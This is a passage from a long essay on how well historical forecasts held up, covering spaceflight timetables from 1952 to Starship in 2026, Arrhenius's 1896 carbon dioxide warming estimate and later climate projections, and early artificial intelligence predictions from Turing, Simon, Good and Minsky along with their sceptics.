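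Clarke also proposed a law: when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he says it is impossible, he is very probably wrong. Clarke supported the law with examples he selected, so it has the same weakness as the collections of wrong quotations. It also covers only whether something is possible, not when it will happen. Clarke recognized the difference, and thought that without the war, atomic energy might have taken most of a century to arrive even after the discovery of fission.

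### The plan of 1969

The first detailed timetable for spaceflight to reach a large public was too cautious about the Moon. In 1952 a group including the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun set out a programme in the American magazine Collier's that included a rotating, ring-shaped space station 250 feet across. They expected the station by 1967 and a possible Moon landing by 1977, according to Heppenheimer's *The Space Shuttle Decision* (1999), a history published by NASA. The Moon landing came in 1969, eight years early, but nobody has yet built a station like the one they described.

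Politics explains both errors. In December 1960 President Eisenhower turned down a plan much like the one NASA later carried out. Five months later, with the physics unchanged, President Kennedy committed to a Moon landing because the Soviet Union was ahead in space and he thought the United States must not look second-best.

In 1969 President Nixon asked the Space Task Group what should follow Apollo. Vice-President Spiro Agnew chaired the group, and its most ambitious member apart from him was Thomas Paine, the head of NASA. NASA gave the group several versions of one programme, which differed mainly in speed, and Heppenheimer lists their dates.

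| | Fastest version | Paine's choice | Slowest version with a Mars landing | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle | 1975 | 1976 | 1977 | First flew in 1981 |
| Station for 12 people | 1975 | 1976 | 1977 | No station has a regular crew this large |
| Station for 50 people | 1980 | 1980 | 1984 | Never built |
| Base on the Moon | 1978 | 1980 | 1983 | Never built |
| Station for 100 people | 1985 | 1985 | 1990 | Never built |
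| First people on Mars | 1981 | 1983 | 1986 | Nobody has gone |

Von Braun told the group that twelve astronauts in two ships could leave Earth orbit on 12 November 1981, reach Mars in August 1982 and return on 14 August 1983. The plan relied on known physics. The ships would use nuclear engines, which heat hydrogen in a reactor. The planned engine had an exhaust speed of about 8 km/s, nearly twice that of the best chemical rockets. An experimental version had run at full power for an hour in the Nevada desert in December 1967.

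The Space Task Group's *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969) included a Mars landing by 1981 only to show the limit of what was technically possible. It rejected that schedule because the cost exceeded what the group expected the government to provide, so treating "Mars by 1981" as the official forecast is a little unfair. Its main options put a landing in the mid-1980s or left the date open, and it recommended aiming for one "before the end of this century". It also said that NASA had the competence and technology to land people on Mars within 15 years.

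That last claim is about feasibility, and it could have been correct, but nobody ever tried. Staff at the Budget Bureau, which reviewed spending for the president, thought a 1981 mission highly unlikely even on engineering grounds alone. The less ambitious target of 2000 failed too, already by more than 25 years.

### O'Neill's space colonies

Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist, tried to make a case for space settlement that didn't depend on enthusiasm for exploration. In his 1976 book *The High Frontier*, he argued that people could live in large artificial habitats in orbit and support themselves by selling solar power to the Earth. He wrote that it was unlikely there would be no such community within 30 years. He said this was not a prediction, but it implied that one would probably exist by 2006. In that year, the only people living in space were the two or three crew members of the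 International Space Station.

Carl Shulman examined O'Neill's plan on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, to find out why it went wrong. O'Neill wanted to put miners on the Moon, where gravity is weak, and use electromagnetic launchers to send the ore to factories in space. The factories would build solar power stations and more factories, so after the first one, little except workers and specialised parts would have to come from Earth. None of this breaks any physical law. Eric Drexler later used the same style of reasoning for molecular-scale machines, starting from known physics to describe machines nobody could yet build.

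The plan failed because of costs, above all the cost of launch. O'Neill used NASA's estimates for the space shuttle, then still in development, which were too low by a factor of more than ten. Specialists he consulted about his most important numbers, including launch costs, told him he was being too cautious. The first factory would have cost between $142 billion and $834 billion in 2020 dollars at O'Neill's prices, and trillions at the shuttle's actual prices.

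Cheap launches might not have saved the plan either. Sunlight in orbit is about four times as strong as the average in a sunny desert, counting nights and weather. O'Neill expected to lose half the power in beaming it down, which leaves a roughly twofold advantage. That advantage would have had to cover the cost of transmitters, radiation damage and very expensive labour. By Shulman's account, solar cells on the ground became twice as cost-effective every five to seven years, so ordinary research repeatedly provided the same gain. The US government spent about $29 billion on research into all kinds of renewable energy between 1948 and 2018, a fraction of the price of O'Neill's first factory.

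O'Neill also assumed that a few thousand people in space could work about as productively as industry on Earth. Shulman finds this hard to believe, because those workers would have had to replace whole supply chains, from mines to solar cell plants, without economies of scale. His objection is partly a matter of judgement, since nobody has tested a factory like this in space. The plan's figure for launch costs, however, was wrong.

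O'Neill's error resembles Strauss's about nuclear electricity. Fuel makes up less than 1% of the cost of a SpaceX rocket, just as uranium is a small part of an electricity bill. The rocket equation gives the amount of fuel a launch needs, but most of the money goes on hardware, and until recently every launch discarded nearly all of it. Knowing the equation was therefore not enough to predict what it would cost to put a kilogram in orbit thirty years later.

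### Where spaceflight stands in late 2026

Launch has finally become much cheaper. Shulman estimates that by 2020 SpaceX had brought the price close to $1,000 per kilogram, 20 to 50 times less than on the shuttle. He thought it could fall at least another tenfold if the company learned to reuse whole rockets without expensive repairs.

Starship, the giant rocket with which SpaceX hopes to do this, first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, ten years after the company's founder, Elon Musk, presented the plan in public (Jones, *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, 2026). The next flight, on 13 November, put 26 satellites into orbit but lost the booster (Xinhua, *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test*, 2026). A day later the launch tower caught the returning upper stage in its mechanical arms, a first according to Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch*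 (2026).

Nobody has walked on the Moon since December 1972. NASA hopes to land astronauts there in 2028, using a version of Starship. That version must refuel in orbit, which SpaceX has not yet demonstrated, according to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026).

Musk's dates for Mars have slipped much as NASA's did. In 2017 he hoped to land cargo there in 2022 and people in 2024. Later, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Elon Musk prépare le vol le plus important de Starship* (2026), he gave even odds of sending an uncrewed Starship by the end of 2026, with crewed landings from 2029. By early December 2026 no Starship had left for Mars. Musk deserves some credit for stating odds, and one miss at even odds proves little. But the 2022 and 2024 dates also passed without a flight, and if his errors were random, some of the flights should have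 come early.

Starship is still real progress. A critic who said in 2016 that nobody would ever get a rocket this large into orbit and recover it would also have been wrong.

### What a reader in 1969 could have known

Much of the evidence against the 1969 timetable was public at the time. The Space Task Group reported that NASA's annual spending had fallen from a peak of almost $6 billion to about $4 billion, and that the workforce had shrunk from 420,000 to 190,000. The group's most ambitious main option needed $8 billion to $10 billion a year by 1980, at least double what NASA was then spending. The group also wrote that frustration over Soviet successes, which had helped to win support for the Moon landing, had faded.

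Voters were not keen to fund a Mars landing. Gallup (1999) reports that in the last week of July 1969, days after the first Moon landing, 39% of Americans favoured setting aside money for one and 53% opposed it. A Newsweek poll that autumn, cited in *The Space Shuttle Decision*, found that 56% wanted Nixon to spend less on space and 10% wanted him to spend more. The chairman of the Senate space committee said it was not the time to commit to Mars. Even the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, the engineers' professional society, said that summer that starting to build vehicles for Mars was technically possible but not reasonable.

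These polls are weaker evidence than they seem. Gallup also found that through most of the 1960s less than half the public thought the Moon landing was worth its cost, and NASA landed there anyway. The end of the race with the Soviet Union was better evidence. Kennedy had overridden public doubts because of that race, and the United States had won it by 1969.

Other evidence was available only to insiders. In the summer of 1969, Budget Bureau staff were working out what NASA could do with $1.5 billion a year and no astronauts. In September, John Ehrlichman, one of Nixon's closest advisers, told Agnew that there was no money for a Mars trip and that the president had already decided. Paine asked for about $4.5 billion in new funding for 1971. Heppenheimer describes repeated cuts that reduced the request to $3.33 billion, with nothing even for studies of a crewed flight to Mars. In the spring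 of 1970, an attempt in the House of Representatives to remove all money for the shuttle and station failed on a 53–53 tie.

An outsider who knew none of this could still have estimated the odds. A landing in the early 1980s needed Congress and at least two presidents to approve rising budgets about twelve years in a row. If each budget had a 90% chance of approval once the earlier ones had passed, the chance of all twelve passing was 28%. And 90% was generous for an agency whose spending had been falling for three years. So even a reader who accepted all of von Braun's engineering might reasonably have put the chance of people on Mars by 1983 below 10%.

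Some of the engineers saw this too. After the Moon landing, von Braun remarked that Apollo had spoiled the people at NASA, who seemed to be waiting for another president to offer them a planet. In 1989 the first President Bush proposed returning to the Moon and going on to Mars. Platoff (2001) recalls in *Eyes on the Red Planet* working on the plan, which ended when Congress declined to pay for it.

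Nixon made the most accurate forecast of the period. The Planetary Society's *How Richard Nixon Changed NASA* (2014) quotes his statement in December 1972, as the last Apollo crew was flying home, that this might be the last time in the century that people walked on the Moon. He was right, but having helped to cut NASA's budget gave him an advantage over the engineers in predicting this.

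## Warming from carbon dioxide: a prediction of 1896 that held

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 5 to 6 °C, slightly more than he believed the climate had warmed since the last ice age. This was an enormous effect to attribute to a trace gas that industry produces, and nobody at the time knew whether the amount in the air was changing. Unlike a landing on Mars, which needed governments to vote for it year after year, the warming needed only that people kept burning coal. His estimate was probably too high, and he expected the warming to come much later than it did, but his theory has held up for 130 years.

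In his paper of 1896, Arrhenius calculated how much the Earth would warm if carbon dioxide rose by a given amount. He was trying to explain the ice ages, and the paper doesn't predict that coal will warm the Earth.

### A calculation from moonlight

The calculation starts from the conservation of energy. Over a year, the Earth sends about as much heat into space as it receives from the Sun. Sunlight passes through the air easily, but water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb much of the heat that the ground gives off as infrared radiation. If the air holds back more of this heat, the Earth warms until it again loses as much as it gains. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so ground at 15 °C must warm by about 0.7 °C to radiate 1% more.

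Arrhenius then needed to know how much heat carbon dioxide and water vapour each absorb, but he couldn't afford the apparatus to measure it. *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature* instead uses the American astronomer Samuel Langley's measurements of infrared radiation from the Moon, whose temperature Arrhenius took to be close to the Earth's. When the Moon is low, its rays cross more air and therefore more carbon dioxide. On humid nights they also cross more water vapour. By comparing 24 sets of readings, Arrhenius could estimate each gas's effect separately. The readings were poor, and in three cases they implied that a gas strengthened the rays passing through it. He called this a physical absurdity and set the absorption in those cases to zero.

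*Arrhenius' 1896 Model of the Greenhouse Effect in Context* (Crawford, 1997) describes how Arrhenius calculated the warming from a given rise in carbon dioxide for each part of the globe and each season. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which also absorbs heat, so he then recalculated with the extra vapour. The project took most of a year and between 10,000 and 100,000 calculations. He found that doubling carbon dioxide would cause warming of about 5 °C near the equator and 6 °C in the far north.

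He assumed that clouds, winds and ocean currents would stay the same. He also warned that his figures for a doubling went beyond the range of Langley's data and were certainly somewhat too high. In his popular book *Worlds in the Making* (1908), he lowered the estimate to 4 °C.

### Why each doubling adds the same warming

Arrhenius noticed in his results that multiplying the carbon dioxide by a fixed factor adds a roughly fixed number of degrees. In modern notation,

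ΔT = S log₂(C/C₀)

where ΔT is the warming, C₀ and C are the old and new concentrations, and S is the climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from one doubling. Going from 280 to 560 parts per million adds S degrees, and adding another S takes a rise to 1,120.

The rule holds because carbon dioxide absorbs very strongly at certain wavelengths and more weakly on either side. At the strongest wavelengths, a little gas already blocks nearly all the heat in a narrow band, so adding more matters mainly at the edges of this band. Absorption weakens by roughly the same factor with each equal step away from the centre, so each doubling of the gas widens the blocked band by about the same amount.

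Before industry, the air contained about 280 parts per million. All Our Yesterdays' *December 11, 1895* (2022) gives about 419 for December 2022, and the level has risen since. If S is 3 °C, the 2022 level implies

3 × log₂(419/280) = 3 × 0.58 ≈ 1.7 °C

and each further 10 parts per million adds about 0.1 °C. Arrhenius's original sensitivity of about 5.5 °C would give 3.2 °C. The planet had actually warmed by almost 1.5 °C around 2024, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026). This isn't a precise test of either number, because the formula gives the warming after the oceans have caught up. It also leaves out other gases, which add warming, and particles of pollution, which reduce it.

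### The saturation objection

In 1900 the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström published an apparent refutation of the prediction. His assistant, Herr Koch, had sent infrared radiation through a tube containing somewhat less carbon dioxide than a column of air reaching the top of the atmosphere. The gas absorbed about 10% of the radiation. When Koch reduced the amount of gas by a third, it still absorbed about 9.6%. Ångström concluded that the gas was already absorbing nearly all it could, so adding more would make little difference. The instruments of the time also showed water vapour absorbing at the same wavelengths.

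Most experts found this decisive. The American Institute of Physics quotes a 1941 US Weather Bureau publication that called the overlap with water vapour a "fatal blow" to the theory. According to Physics Today's *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* (1997), scientists learned almost nothing of value about global warming for more than half a century after 1896.

Koch's measurement was slightly off, since the true figure for the smaller amount of gas was about 9%. The more serious mistake was to treat the atmosphere as a single slab. Air absorbs and re-emits heat from the ground many times, until the heat reaches a height where there is too little gas above to stop it escaping into space. Adding carbon dioxide raises that height to where the air is colder and radiates less, so the Earth loses less heat than it gains and warms. If the height rises by 150 metres, and air cools by 6.5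 °C per kilometre, the surface must warm by about 1 °C, not counting the effect of any extra water vapour. The surface warms even if the lower air is completely opaque to heat, and there is too little water vapour high up to mask the effect of the added carbon dioxide.

Arrhenius understood much of this. His 1896 paper allowed for heat escaping from a cold layer about 15 kilometres up, and he answered Ångström in a long paper of 1901, but hardly anyone noticed. A mistake in physics is easier to catch than a failure of imagination, but other scientists still have to read the correction and be able to check it. A full check needed quantum theory, better measurements and digital computers, and the physicist Gilbert Plass carried one out in 1956. Scientists in 1900 therefore had good reason to doubt Arrhenius, but those who called Ångström's objection fatal were overconfident.

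Scientists also expected the oceans to absorb any extra carbon dioxide. In 1957 the oceanographer Roger Revelle realised that the chemistry of seawater limited the surface layer to taking up only about a tenth as much as a simple calculation suggested. In 1960 the chemist Charles David Keeling reported precise measurements showing that the level of carbon dioxide in the air was rising.

### Later estimates

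| Year | Who | Warming from a doubling | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Arrhenius | 5–6 °C | Langley's Moon readings |
| 1908 | Arrhenius | 4 °C | Newer absorption data |
| 1938 | Guy Callendar | 2 °C | Radiation only |
| 1956 | Plass | 3–4 °C | Detailed computer calculation of radiation |
| 1967 | Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald | A little over 2 °C | Added rising warm air and extra water vapour |
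| 1979 | Charney report, US National Academy of Sciences | 1.5–4.5 °C | Comparison of early climate models |
| 2021 | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Likely 2.5–4 °C, best estimate 3 °C | Physical processes, observed warming and past climates |

Some of the agreement is luck. Plass left out the extra water vapour, which roughly doubles the warming, and still got 3 to 4 °C. Better evidence comes from geologists' estimates of past carbon dioxide and temperature, which don't depend on computer models and also give about 3 °C per doubling, plus or minus a degree.

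In 1938 Callendar, an English steam engineer, argued that carbon dioxide had risen by about 10% in a century and was already warming the Earth. His theory was right, but the American Institute of Physics attributes most of the warming up to 1940, his main evidence, to natural causes. It also considers that his critics reasoned well enough given what they knew.

### A date thousands of years too late

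The geologist Arvid Högbom, a colleague of Arrhenius, calculated that the world's coal fires each year added carbon dioxide equal to about a thousandth of the amount already in the air. He described this source as temporary. Arrhenius thought carbon dioxide would take perhaps three thousand years to double at the 1896 rate. A doubling now looks possible by the late 21st century, about two hundred years after his paper.

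By 1908 Arrhenius expected industry to change the air's carbon dioxide level noticeably within a few centuries. He could have calculated an even earlier date from the figures in *Worlds in the Making*. Coal burning had grown from 510 million tons in 1890 to 890 million in 1904, or about 4% a year. Each year it released one part in 700 of the carbon dioxide already in the air, and Arrhenius thought the sea would absorb five-sixths of that. If coal burning stayed constant, carbon dioxide would take 700 × 6 = 4,200 years to double. If coal burning kept growing by 4% a year, carbon dioxide would double in about 130 years, in the early 2030s.

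That date would have been too early, but by decades, not millennia. Nobody in 1904 had a good reason to expect a century of 4% growth, and official forecasts of nuclear capacity later failed because they extended a growth trend. A careful forecaster would have given a range from about one century to several thousand years. Instead, scientists kept assuming constant emissions, as Revelle did in 1957 when he predicted a rise of no more than 40%.

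Arrhenius hoped that warming would bring milder climates and larger harvests, especially in cold countries. But an American newspaper notice from 1902, reproduced by the Zinn Education Project, reported that by his theory coal would eventually heat the Earth almost to boiling point and wipe out humanity, though nothing in his tables supports this.

### Testing 17 projections

A temperature forecast combines a theory of how the climate responds with inputs, such as how much carbon dioxide people will emit. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, tested the two separately. They searched for papers published before the early 1990s that projected both temperature and carbon dioxide, then added the main projections from the first three IPCC reports, for a total of 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They chose papers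 by content, not by whether their projections came true, which avoids the main weakness of collections of famous predictions.

They first compared the projected warming with the warming observed from publication to 2017, or to the projection's end date if that came earlier. Ten of the 17 projections matched the observations within the margin of error. Four were too high and three too low.

They then corrected for the inputs. Climate scientists measure the combined effect of gases and particles as forcing, the change in the Earth's heat balance in watts per square metre. For each projection, and for the real world, the team calculated

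implied warming from a doubling = 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF

where ΔT is the warming, ΔF is the change in forcing from human activity, and 3.7 is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. This measures warming while the gas is still building up, so it is lower than S. A model that assumed too many emissions can still pass if it produced the right amount of warming for them. On this test, 14 of the 17 matched.

The best-known miss is a 1988 projection by James Hansen of NASA, which featured prominently in testimony to Congress. The scenario he considered most plausible gave about 54% too much warming. Its forcing grew 27% too fast, mainly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, gases used in refrigerators. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model warmed about 21% too much for its forcing, an excess within the margin of error. Wrong inputs therefore explain somewhat more than half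 of the miss.

The rise from 10 matches to 14 overstates how much the correction helped. Nobody knows the real forcing exactly, which widens the margins of error and makes a match easier. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction. Several 1970s models scored worse afterwards because two of their errors had cancelled out. Leaving out the time the oceans take to warm had exaggerated the projected warming, while leaving out gases other than carbon dioxide had reduced it.

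Even so, 0.69 is a good score, and the early projections were risky. In the early 1970s scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, so anyone who extended the trend would have predicted further cooling. Plass had taken a similar risk in 1956, when he wrote that continued warming to the end of the century would firmly establish the theory. The warming continued, and in 2001 the IPCC announced that it had detected the human effect.

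The correction is the right way to judge the physics, but it would not have helped a government planning sea walls in 1988, which needed to know how much warming would occur.

### Why the theory lasted

Arrhenius had poor data, but his prediction of warming held because the direction of the temperature change hardly depended on them. A planet that loses less heat than it gains must warm, and laboratory work had already shown that carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation. Only a few steps connect those facts to a warmer surface, and scientists could eventually measure both the gas and the temperature. Averaging over the whole planet also removes much of the variation that makes local weather hard to predict. Few general theories lead so directly to a forecast. O'Neill's space colonies, for example, were also consistent with physics, but they had to be profitable as well.

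The size of the warming was harder to establish than its direction, because it depends on details that can't be worked out from energy conservation alone. The hardest to predict is how clouds respond, since they both reflect sunlight and trap heat. Arrhenius held them constant. Largely because of clouds, the IPCC's estimate of the warming in 2013 still ranged from 1.5 to 4.5 °C, the same range the Charney report gave 34 years earlier.

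## The first forecasts of artificial intelligence, 1950 to 1973

The first people to forecast artificial intelligence (AI) had no physical law to reason from, as Arrhenius had with the conservation of energy. They had only a few small programs and a theory of what thinking is. They believed that machines could do most of what human minds do, and they now look largely right about that. But nearly all their dates were too early, some by half a century or more.

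The mathematician Alan Turing made the earliest of these forecasts in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), which replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. *We are passing the Turing test right on schedule* (Lemire, 2016) quotes his prediction that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. A judge who guessed would have a 50% chance. Turing also expected educated people to speak of machines thinking by the end of the century "without expecting to be contradicted".

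The best-known predictions come from a talk that Herbert Simon wrote with Allen Newell and gave in Pittsburgh in November 1957. The two later shared the Turing Award for their work on AI. In the published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and write music that critics would accept as having "considerable aesthetic value". They also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs or statements about them. In 1960 Simon added that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". People often date this line to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book.

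I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, argued that a good enough machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to an "explosion" of intelligence. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he put the explosion in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take 10 years. That was 16 years later than his 1962 estimate for the explosion.

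Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 then and died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

### How the predictions turned out

| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Judges at most 70% right after five minutes | About 2000 | True by the mid-2020s |
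| Simon and Newell, 1957 | World chess champion | 1967 | True in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Important new theorem | 1967 | True in 2026, or 1996 on a generous reading |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Music that critics value | 1967 | Missed; too vague to date |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Most psychological theories written as programs | 1967 | Never came true |
| Simon, 1960 | Any work a man can do | 1980 | Not yet true |
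| Good, 1962 | Intelligence explosion | 1978 | Has not happened |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine more likely than not | 2000 | Not yet built |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | 1990s | Missed; close to true in 2026 |

Turing's 70% was a modest target, and he specified a computer with storage for about a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes. Ordinary computers had that much by 2000, so his hardware forecast was good. The language models that eventually fooled judges needed far more storage.

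IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, thirty years after the forecast's deadline (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020).

The theorem took longer. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, but few mathematicians would have called it one of their most important problems. By a stricter standard, the theorem did not come until May 2026, when, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs in a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model used tools from number theory that the mathematicians involved had considered far-fetched for a problem in plane geometry.

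Much bigger results followed within months. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the day after its release.

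The other two predictions from 1957 are harder to score. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music when Simon spoke, and a judge he trusted found the results aesthetically interesting. By the 1990s a program could imitate Bach well enough to fool an audience. But Simon and Newell never said which critics had to approve, or how many. The prediction about psychology depended on whether psychologists would choose to write their theories as programs. Some did, including Newell, but most did not.

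Simon's prediction about "any work" is still false in late 2026, especially for physical work. But he did guess well which jobs would take longest to automate. In the same passage, he expected people to keep their greatest advantage in working in rough, irregular surroundings and in face-to-face services.

### Thinking as symbol manipulation

Everyone who made these forecasts, except Turing, had seen early programs work, and the programs were impressive for their time. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had written one that found proofs in logic. It worked backward from the statement to be proved towards statements it already had, using rules of thumb, or heuristics, to choose which steps to try. Other programs played draughts fairly well, designed small electric motors and learned to tell the letter O from the letter A.

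Simon and Newell believed that thinking consists of manipulating symbols according to rules, and that intuition and insight are good heuristics for choosing among the possible manipulations. If so, a program that proves theorems is already thinking, and further progress requires only more rules and faster machines. Many in the field also believed that a few general principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that studying chess was as good a way as any to find them. They could have noticed that people are often brilliant at chess but not at other things, or the reverse.

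This model breaks down as problems grow. Suppose that a proof allows ten choices at each step. A five-step proof is one of 10⁵, or 100,000, possible sequences, which a computer can search, but a twenty-step proof is one of 10²⁰. A heuristic that correctly discards eight of the ten choices at every step would shrink the twenty-step search to 2²⁰, about a million sequences, which is feasible. At sixty steps, however, the same heuristic would leave 2⁶⁰, about 10¹⁸, and a computer trying a million sequences a second would need more than 36,000 years to search them. Researchers call this rapid growth the combinatorial explosion. Because of it, a method can succeed on every small problem its inventors try and still be impractical for large ones.

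Simon warned his audience in 1957 that examples of successful programs were "still very few", but made his predictions anyway. This is the pattern Tversky described, in which people are too confident when their evidence is striking but limited.

### What the model left out

Most of what people know is so ordinary that nobody thinks to write it down. To translate "The soup stayed in the bowl until it cracked" into French, a program must determine whether "it" refers to the soup, which is feminine, or the bowl, which is masculine. Grammar doesn't settle this, so the program also needs the fact that bowls crack and soup doesn't, along with millions of similar facts.

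Seeing and moving were also much harder for machines than logic. In 1970 Life magazine reported that Shakey, a robot at Stanford, could travel about the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, but it could barely get down a straight corridor. Good had come closer than most to anticipating this difficulty. He thought the main problem might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would probably be possible at many times the cost, and a baby Newton for only slightly more. But this argument gave him no reason to expect a machine with a lizard's intelligence by the 1970s.

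Early researchers also badly underestimated how much computing power they needed. In 1961 Minsky said it was unlikely but still possible that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times as fast as that machine.

The largest omission was learning from data. Today's systems are neural networks, which adjust billions of numerical connections by training on enormous collections of text and images, and nobody writes down the rules they use. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require something similar, machines whose components have no easily described job individually and do something meaningful only in large groups. But he expected no spectacular results from simulated brains for a decade or two, because the simulations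 had at most a few thousand neurons. Minsky, though optimistic about AI in general, helped to discourage this approach. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert published proofs of what simple neural networks could not do, and funding for neural network research soon fell to almost nothing.

Like Szilard in his 1934 patent, the optimists were right about the general claim but mostly wrong about the mechanism. Symbol manipulation did remain important for checking proofs. Simon had remarked in 1957 that a simple algorithm could check a proof, and that the creative part was finding one. In 2026 neural networks found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and rule-following programs checked it.

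### Dreyfus, Lighthill and other sceptics

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most substantial early criticism in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which he expanded into the 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that AI researchers, like the alchemists, had taken some early successes as proof that they were on the right track. He believed people usually see at once what matters in a situation, without listing the facts and applying rules to them, so he expected programs made of explicit rules to keep failing outside simple, artificial problems.

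Some historians of AI portray Dreyfus as badly informed, and others as largely vindicated. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, expected to agree with the first group until he read Dreyfus's 1965 report. He concluded that Dreyfus was mostly right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers barely replied, and often misstated Dreyfus's argument when they did.

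Later events support the narrow version of Dreyfus's case. Programs of hand-written rules did stall, and the systems that replaced them learn from examples, which fits his view that skill is more than following rules. The broad version failed because Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the techniques of the time, and digital computers now do many of the things on his list. Chess is also a problem for his view, because Deep Blue won mainly by searching through enormous numbers of positions, without the intuition he thought a master needed.

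James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. He blamed its disappointing results largely on the combinatorial explosion and saw little future in general-purpose AI, as opposed to industrial automation and the study of the brain. The government then ended its support for AI at all but two universities.

Lighthill was right about the programs he reviewed, but his outlook was too pessimistic even for the next fifteen years. Britain restored the funding in the 1980s, when companies were buying expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. By 1986, one of these systems was saving the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year. In the longer run, Lighthill was also wrong to doubt that one program could handle many kinds of task, since a single model can now translate, write software and prove theorems.

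Other sceptics made worse forecasts because they said machines would never do certain things. *Overconfident Pessimism* quotes the mathematician George Polya, who thought nobody could ever build a machine that draws probabilistic inferences. Researchers were building them in earnest by the late 1980s. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that translation needs intuition, which computers can't have. Taube and the philosopher John Lucas also appealed to Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system containing arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They concluded that a machine, being such a system, could never match a mind. But nobody has shown that human minds escape a similar limit, and machines have since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for over a century.

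The sceptical forecasts that have held up best did not claim that machines would never succeed. An American advisory committee correctly reported in 1966 that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". Shannon expected machines smarter than people to be a long way off, if they ever came. John Pierce of Bell Labs responded to Minsky's bets in 1961 by asking how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

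### How much hype there was

Muehlhauser found that optimism about AI did peak between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers commonly exaggerate it. The worst example is Life's 1970 report that Minsky predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. His denial is easier to believe because the article made other errors, such as calling Turing "Ronald". Minsky later said he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who said it would take between four and four hundred years. But Muehlhauser could trace that joke back only to the late 1970s, after the early hopes had failed.

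He also thinks Simon's line about "any work" sounds less extreme in context, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. This seems right about Simon's prediction for employment, but not about his claim about what machines could do. Comparative advantage depends on relative costs, so it could keep people employed even if machines were able to do every job.

Better evidence comes from a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said later than that. Nearly three quarters therefore rejected the kind of early date that Simon and Minsky had predicted. But the 59% who chose one of the two earlier ranges expected human-level AI by 2022, which was also too early. The survey took place at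 the end of the period, when some of the enthusiasm had probably worn off, and it didn't measure how confident the respondents were.

Muehlhauser guesses that, as an outsider at the time, he might well have believed the optimists if he had studied the field for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to them. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits that he can't know how Dreyfus's arguments would have seemed to someone unaware of the next fifty years.

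### Always twenty years away

According to a common joke, AI is always about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this against 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

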